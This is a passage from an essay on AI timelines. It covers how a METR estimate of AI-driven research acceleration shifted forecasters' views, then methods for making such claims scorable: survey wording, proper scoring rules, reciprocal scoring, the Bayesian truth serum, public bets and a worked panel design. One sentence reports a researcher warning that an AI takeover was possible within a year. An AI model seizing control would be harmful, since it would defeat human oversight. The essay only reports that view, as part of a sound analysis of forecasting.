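The AI Futures Project made the most detailed change. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had also adopted a new favourite method for predicting when the automated coder will arrive, extrapolating how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, so a credible new estimate of that speed-up was bound to affect their forecasts.

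Before METR's report, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Afterwards all the authors of the November update thought that one would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. METR's report was the biggest single reason, though not the only one. They tried several ways of getting from the new evidence to a date:

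| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for AI's share of research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their main model that match an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 |

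These dates are less independent than they look, since most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's estimate. The last date, from the filtered forecast, may also be too early because it assumes AI has judgment that it doesn't yet have. In the typical run that survives the filter, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. The agents in the open-ended trial were far below that level in the summer, though Anthropic's internal models are stronger. Lifland and colleagues found that the date moved later when they also required the acceleration in May to have been only 1.2.

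METR's estimate was very surprising under the group's old model. Even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. Either the estimate or the model could be wrong. Suppose you start at 4% and think METR would report such an acceleration 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. The report would then raise your probability that it's real to 25%. If you thought METR would make that mistake only 1% of the time, your probability would rise to 77%. So two people with the same starting view could reach very different conclusions, depending on how much they trust an estimate whose best evidence they can't see.

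Others shortened their timelines. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, predicted very rapid progress soon, said an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Cotra considered the METR report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years.

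Mowshowitz barely changed his estimate, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, because he already believed Anthropic and OpenAI, which had been describing a similar acceleration for months. In September, for example, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Mowshowitz asked why it took three people from METR to make others believe what the companies were saying. One good answer is that the companies, unlike METR, were preparing to sell shares or raise money.

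Some disagreements narrowed. Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo had differed by more than two years in December 2025 about when the automated coder would arrive, but in November both expected an even more capable AI in 2027. They shared a model that links research speed to dates, so a new estimate of speed moved both their forecasts in the same direction.

Sceptics about AI's ability to do open-ended research had no such link. In September, Naam's *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) had made a sceptical case about AI improving itself. Five days after METR's report, Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani published their argument that the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks is growing. They already expected rapid progress on checkable tasks, so they could accept that the AECI was rising 1.9 times as fast without changing their view of when AI will be able to run a research programme.

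## How can a disputed threshold be turned into a question that can be scored?

Nobody had settled beforehand what METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic would mean for the sceptics' forecasts. Vaguer claims have the same problem. Suppose one researcher says that a new model "can automate AI research" and another disagrees. The first may mean that the model can run experiments without help, while the second may take the claim to mean that a lab could close its research department, so no result could prove either of them wrong.

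### From a slogan to a question

The two opponents can improve the claim one detail at a time:

| Version | What they could still argue about |
|---|---|
| This model can automate AI research. | Whether "automate" means a test score, replacing people or acceleration |
| AI is making progress at Anthropic three times as fast. | Three times as fast as when, and by what measure |
| Anthropic's capabilities index (AECI) is rising three times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. | Over what period, and who does the calculation |
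| METR will report that the AECI rose by at least 45 points from 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2028. | What happens if the index changes or METR loses access |
| The same, with a rule for each of those cases | Whether AI caused the rise |

The figure of 45 is three times the index's rise in the baseline period, which was about 15 points a year. Specifying the number of points is safer than specifying the ratio, because METR's estimates of the current acceleration depended heavily on which analysis was used. Opponents who had agreed only on "three times" could each choose the analysis that suited them.

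Murphy and colleagues, who run the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel (LEAP), wrote a good set of backup rules for a forecast about the FrontierMath benchmark. The forecast is normally judged by the scores Epoch AI reports. If Epoch AI changes the problems, the institute will pay for tests on the April 2025 version. If nobody has reported a score for a year, perhaps because models score over 90%, at least three outside experts will decide the answer. The institute may also adjust or reject a score if a model saw the problems in training, which leaves it a lot of discretion.

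The AECI question needs similar rules. If Anthropic revises the index, METR could recalculate the result with the version in use on 1 July 2027. If METR loses access, switching to Epoch AI's public index, with the required number of points fixed in advance, would be better than cancelling the question. Cancelling would let Anthropic get rid of an awkward question by withdrawing access.

Whether AI caused the rise has to be asked separately. For a forecast about AI solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, Murphy and colleagues would count AI's help as substantial if most of a panel of five specialists agreed that its contribution was original, important and "likely could not have been produced without the AI". This still relies on judgment, but it is clear in advance who will judge and what they must decide.

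Each rewrite also moves the question further from the original claim. A sceptic who thinks the AECI measures the wrong thing should say so before the result is known. If a yes result wouldn't change the sceptic's mind at all, the two sides need another measure, such as success at open-ended research.

### How LEAP's scenario question went wrong

Murphy and colleagues had more trouble with a question about AI progress in general. They described a slow scenario for the end of 2030 in which AI is a capable assistant, a moderate one in which it is an effective collaborator, and a rapid one in which it can surpass the best human minds and do years of research in days, weeks or months. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, say each scenario best matched AI's progress. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%.

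The institute's November 2025 report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted vote share isn't a probability, since a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. The blogger titotal also made this argument. By 2 December the institute had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

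The difference can be large. Suppose a forecaster thinks that rapid progress has a 20% chance, that 80% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened, and that 15% would choose it even if it didn't. The share that this forecaster should expect on average is

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 15% = 28%

So the forecaster's probability of rapid progress is 20%, the average share is 28% and the most likely share is 15%. Which of these to report depends on the scoring, and few people would work that out in the middle of a survey. LEAP scores single-number estimates by their squared error, so the best answer is 28%. If it scored them by their distance from the truth instead, the best answer would be 15%.

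At least one forecaster on the panel misread the question. He admitted in the discussion under Bouchard's post that he had taken it to be about the chance that a scenario would get the most votes. Others may have given their own probability that a scenario would be the best match. The correction fixed the description of what the institute had asked, but readers still can't tell from it which question each forecaster answered.

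Bouchard first objected that even the slow scenario was close to artificial general intelligence, and wanted an option for little or no progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. One of the report's authors replied that asking for the "best matching" scenario lets the slow one cover anything slower, and that some participants thought it had already happened. If some readers think a scenario describes today's AI and others think it describes something close to general intelligence, their answers aren't comparable.

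Wording can matter even more than this. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the same institute in which people gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. The median was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of a lightning strike. To detect an effect like that, organisers have to give two versions of a question to randomly chosen halves of a group and compare the answers.

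### What does a panel's verdict measure?

If a future panel decides the answer, a forecaster's score measures how well they predicted the panel's opinion. That is the same as predicting the truth only if the panel gets it right. A forecaster who thinks AI will triple the speed of research, but that a panel of sceptical academics will deny it, can expect a better score from predicting the denial.

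A forecast that 50% of the panel will vote yes is also hard to interpret. The forecaster may be sure that the panel will divide evenly and so expect the dispute to continue, or may see an even chance of a unanimous yes or a unanimous no and so expect it to end. To find out which, organisers can ask forecasters how likely they think rapid progress is, and then what share of yes votes they'd expect if it happens and if it doesn't.

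Sometimes a panel has to decide, because no instrument measures whether AI caused an acceleration. Opponents can make the panel's verdict less arbitrary. Each side could name one judge, and those two could choose a third. The judges should see the same evidence and answer a narrow question, such as how many points the index would have risen without AI. Their answer will still be an opinion, but it will be harder to predict from their camps alone.

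### Scoring forecasts when an answer arrives

The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning one that rewards honest forecasts. For quantities, LEAP asks for quantiles and uses a rule that penalises errors in one direction more than the other. If a forecaster gives a value that the truth should fall below with probability τ, then

penalty = τ × (truth − forecast) if the truth is higher

penalty = (1 − τ) × (forecast − truth) if the truth is lower

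Suppose someone's 75% quantile for the acceleration is 2. The penalty is 0.75 if the acceleration turns out to be 3, but 0.25 if it turns out to be 1. This pushes people to set the 75% quantile high enough that the truth exceeds it only a quarter of the time.

Evidence suggests that scoring makes people more accurate. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had 1,284 people predict ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, a few weeks ahead. One group competed for five $100 prizes for the best Brier scores, while a control group knew the organisers would draw the winners at random. On a scale where 0 is the control group's average error and lower is better, the median participant got −0.53 in the scored group and −0.34 in the control group. Seventeen superforecasters, whom the organisers also scored, had a median of −0.87, so skill seems to have mattered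 more than the prize.

Prizes can also weaken the incentive to forecast honestly that a proper scoring rule creates. Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top performers can tempt people to exaggerate. If only first place wins a prize, a forecaster who believes 60% may do better to say 95% and hope the event happens.

A conditional question works the same way, except that organisers cancel it if the condition fails. People then have no reason to adjust their forecasts for how likely the condition is, but they may not try hard if it is unlikely. If a test result has a 5% chance, a $100 prize for the best forecast given that result is worth only $5 on average, even to someone sure to win it if the result occurs. Asking for a forecast under every possible result helps, because exactly one of those forecasts will be scored.

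For outcomes decades away, organisers can look for cruxes that resolve much sooner. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed experts to build simple networks of such questions about AI risk. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts, which implied that the new questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. This measures how much forecasters expect to learn, which may differ from how much they will learn. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast human near-extinction from AI before 2100 given the answers to four of these questions. Once the short-term questions resolve, organisers can see who predicted them well, but they will have to wait much longer to learn whether the questions were good indicators of the long-term outcome.

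### Scoring forecasts when no answer arrives

Karger and colleagues designed reciprocal scoring for questions whose answers can never be observed, such as how fast Anthropic would have progressed in 2027 without AI. Organisers divide good forecasters into two separate groups and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. Forecasters who expect the other group to work hard and report honestly can best predict its median by giving their own best estimate of the truth.

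In the same experiment, a third group competed to match a panel of superforecasters. Its median score was −0.52, almost the same as with Brier scoring, but it did slightly worse when the researchers scored whole ranges instead of central estimates. Karger and colleagues then had two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimate how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change the number of COVID-19 deaths in the US. The teams converged, and the researchers think their recommendations hold up in hindsight.

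Karger and colleagues list several ways the method can fail. Friends in different groups can agree on their answers, and lazy forecasters can all settle on an obvious number. Forecasters may also ignore information that only they have. To counter this, they suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that none of them will. Large teams don't help with an unreleased model, because a lab researcher who has seen its results, and knows that the other group hasn't, will be rewarded for ignoring them.

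Forecasters who are scored on how well they match each other are also rewarded for errors they share. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. A forecaster paid to match their median would have lost money by saying 50%, even though that was closer to the outcome. The experiment provides little evidence about this danger, because its questions covered only the next few weeks, and superforecasters have good records on such questions.

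Even so, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) proposes using forecasters' predictions of each other's judgments more widely, for example to identify informative questions and insightful explanations. This seems less risky than using them to settle a threshold, since a badly chosen question does less damage than a wrong verdict.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, is meant to make people report their opinions honestly. Everyone answers a multiple-choice question and predicts how many others will choose each answer. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score for an answer as

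score = ln(share who gave the answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

Suppose a lab asks its staff whether AI has at least doubled their output, and asks them to predict what share of staff will give each answer. If 30% say yes and the geometric means of the predicted shares are 20% for yes and 79% for no, a yes scores 0.41 and a no scores −0.12. Yes scores higher, even though most said no, because it is more common than people predicted.

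This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. An employee who privately thinks AI hasn't helped much will expect that opinion to be more common than colleagues predict, and so will expect the honest answer to score well. Anthropic could have used this method in its surveys, where staff may have had reasons to give convenient answers.

Weaver and Prelec tested the method by asking 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, including 24 that the researchers had invented. Participants with a chance of a bonus for a high truth-serum score claimed to recognise fewer invented items than the control group and about as many real ones, even when the researchers also paid them 10 cents for each item they said they recognised. The researchers had also told these participants that honesty would pay, which could explain part of the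 effect, though people in another experiment seemed to learn this without being told.

Lehmann (2024) reviewed the research on methods of this kind and found limited and generally weak evidence that they make people more truthful. Most are too complicated to explain to participants. The theory behind the truth serum also assumes that people share the same prior beliefs, which is doubtful for AI. Even if it works perfectly, it only produces honest opinions, which can still be wrong. The developers in METR's first trial were probably honest when they said that AI had sped them up, but the trial found that it had slowed them down.

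### Public bets

Two people who disagree about a probability can always find odds that both consider favourable. If a believer gives the 45-point rise a 60% chance and a sceptic gives it 10%, they could bet at 35%. The believer pays $35 if the rise doesn't happen and receives $65 if it does. Each expects to gain $25 on average. They can also agree to call off the bet if some condition fails.

A bet forces people to agree on wording, and a public bet makes it embarrassing to reinterpret the claim later. But it may not change anyone's mind. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would get cheaper, after inflation, over the next ten years. Simon won, but Ehrlich kept his views on scarcity. That was partly reasonable, because economists later calculated that Ehrlich would have won in many other decades of the twentieth century.

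Another problem with bets about AI is that someone who expects AI to transform the economy, or to kill everyone, may not value money that arrives afterwards. The sceptic can solve this by paying the believer now and getting the money back with interest if the world stays normal, provided the believer can be trusted to repay it.

### A worked design

In a hypothetical example, a panel of 24 people forecasts whether the AECI will rise by at least 45 points from 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2028. Eight members come from AI companies, eight are academics who doubt that AI will soon automate research, and eight are superforecasters.

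In January 2027 the organisers test the wording by asking outsiders to explain each question in their own words. This is worth a month because LEAP had to drop a question about AI in schools that forecasters had understood in opposite ways.

In February the members answer 20 seed questions about quantities that will be known by April, such as the next models' benchmark scores. The Forecasting Research Institute has already asked its panel about METR's next time horizons, so the organisers can copy that format. They should also ask about less closely related quantities, such as how long people take to finish a new set of research tasks.

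Twenty questions are too few to identify the best forecasters. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes about 100 to tell consistently accurate people from lucky ones. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review other signs of skill for when organisers can't wait for that many questions to resolve, including how well people predict others' forecasts. The organisers would publish an equally weighted forecast beside any weighted one.

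In April the members make conditional forecasts about a larger version of the open-ended research trial by Kirgis and colleagues. AI agents will work on 20 unpublished research questions, and the researchers who originally studied them will accept or reject the resulting papers by 30 June. Everyone writes down the chance of each of three results and the chance of a 45-point rise given each. Two invented members might answer like this:

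| | Fewer than 5 papers accepted | 5 to 9 accepted | 10 or more accepted | Overall chance of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer: chance of this result | 20% | 30% | 50% | |
| Believer: chance of the rise if it happens | 30% | 45% | 65% | 52% |
| Sceptic: chance of this result | 75% | 20% | 5% | |
| Sceptic: chance of the rise if it happens | 5% | 15% | 50% | 9% |

They start 43 percentage points apart. The trial should bring them to within 25, 30 or 15 points of each other, depending on which of the three results occurs, because much of their disagreement is about how the trial will go. If either member then refuses to change their estimate, the organisers publish the member's post-trial forecast next to the one from April, along with the member's explanation.

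The scoring date is 30 September 2028, which gives METR three months to calculate the rise in the AECI. Suppose the reviewers accepted six papers and the AECI rose by 38 points. The believer made the better forecast of the trial, which tests what AI can do. Adding up the squared errors for the three possible results gives 0.78 for the believer and about 1.21 for the sceptic. The sceptic made the better forecast of the rise, which tests what follows from that ability, with a Brier score of 0.15², or about 0.02, against the believer's 0.45², or about 0.20. With only one case, either result could easily be luck.

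The organisers also ask how much of any acceleration AI caused. For this, they split the panel into two groups, each with members of every camp, and use reciprocal scoring. Members can bet publicly on the 45-point rise, except for Anthropic's staff, who could influence the rise.

The question about cause is the weakest part of this design. Everyone on the panel will have read METR's guess that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic in 2026. If both groups answer 80%, they will get full marks for agreeing, even if METR was wrong.
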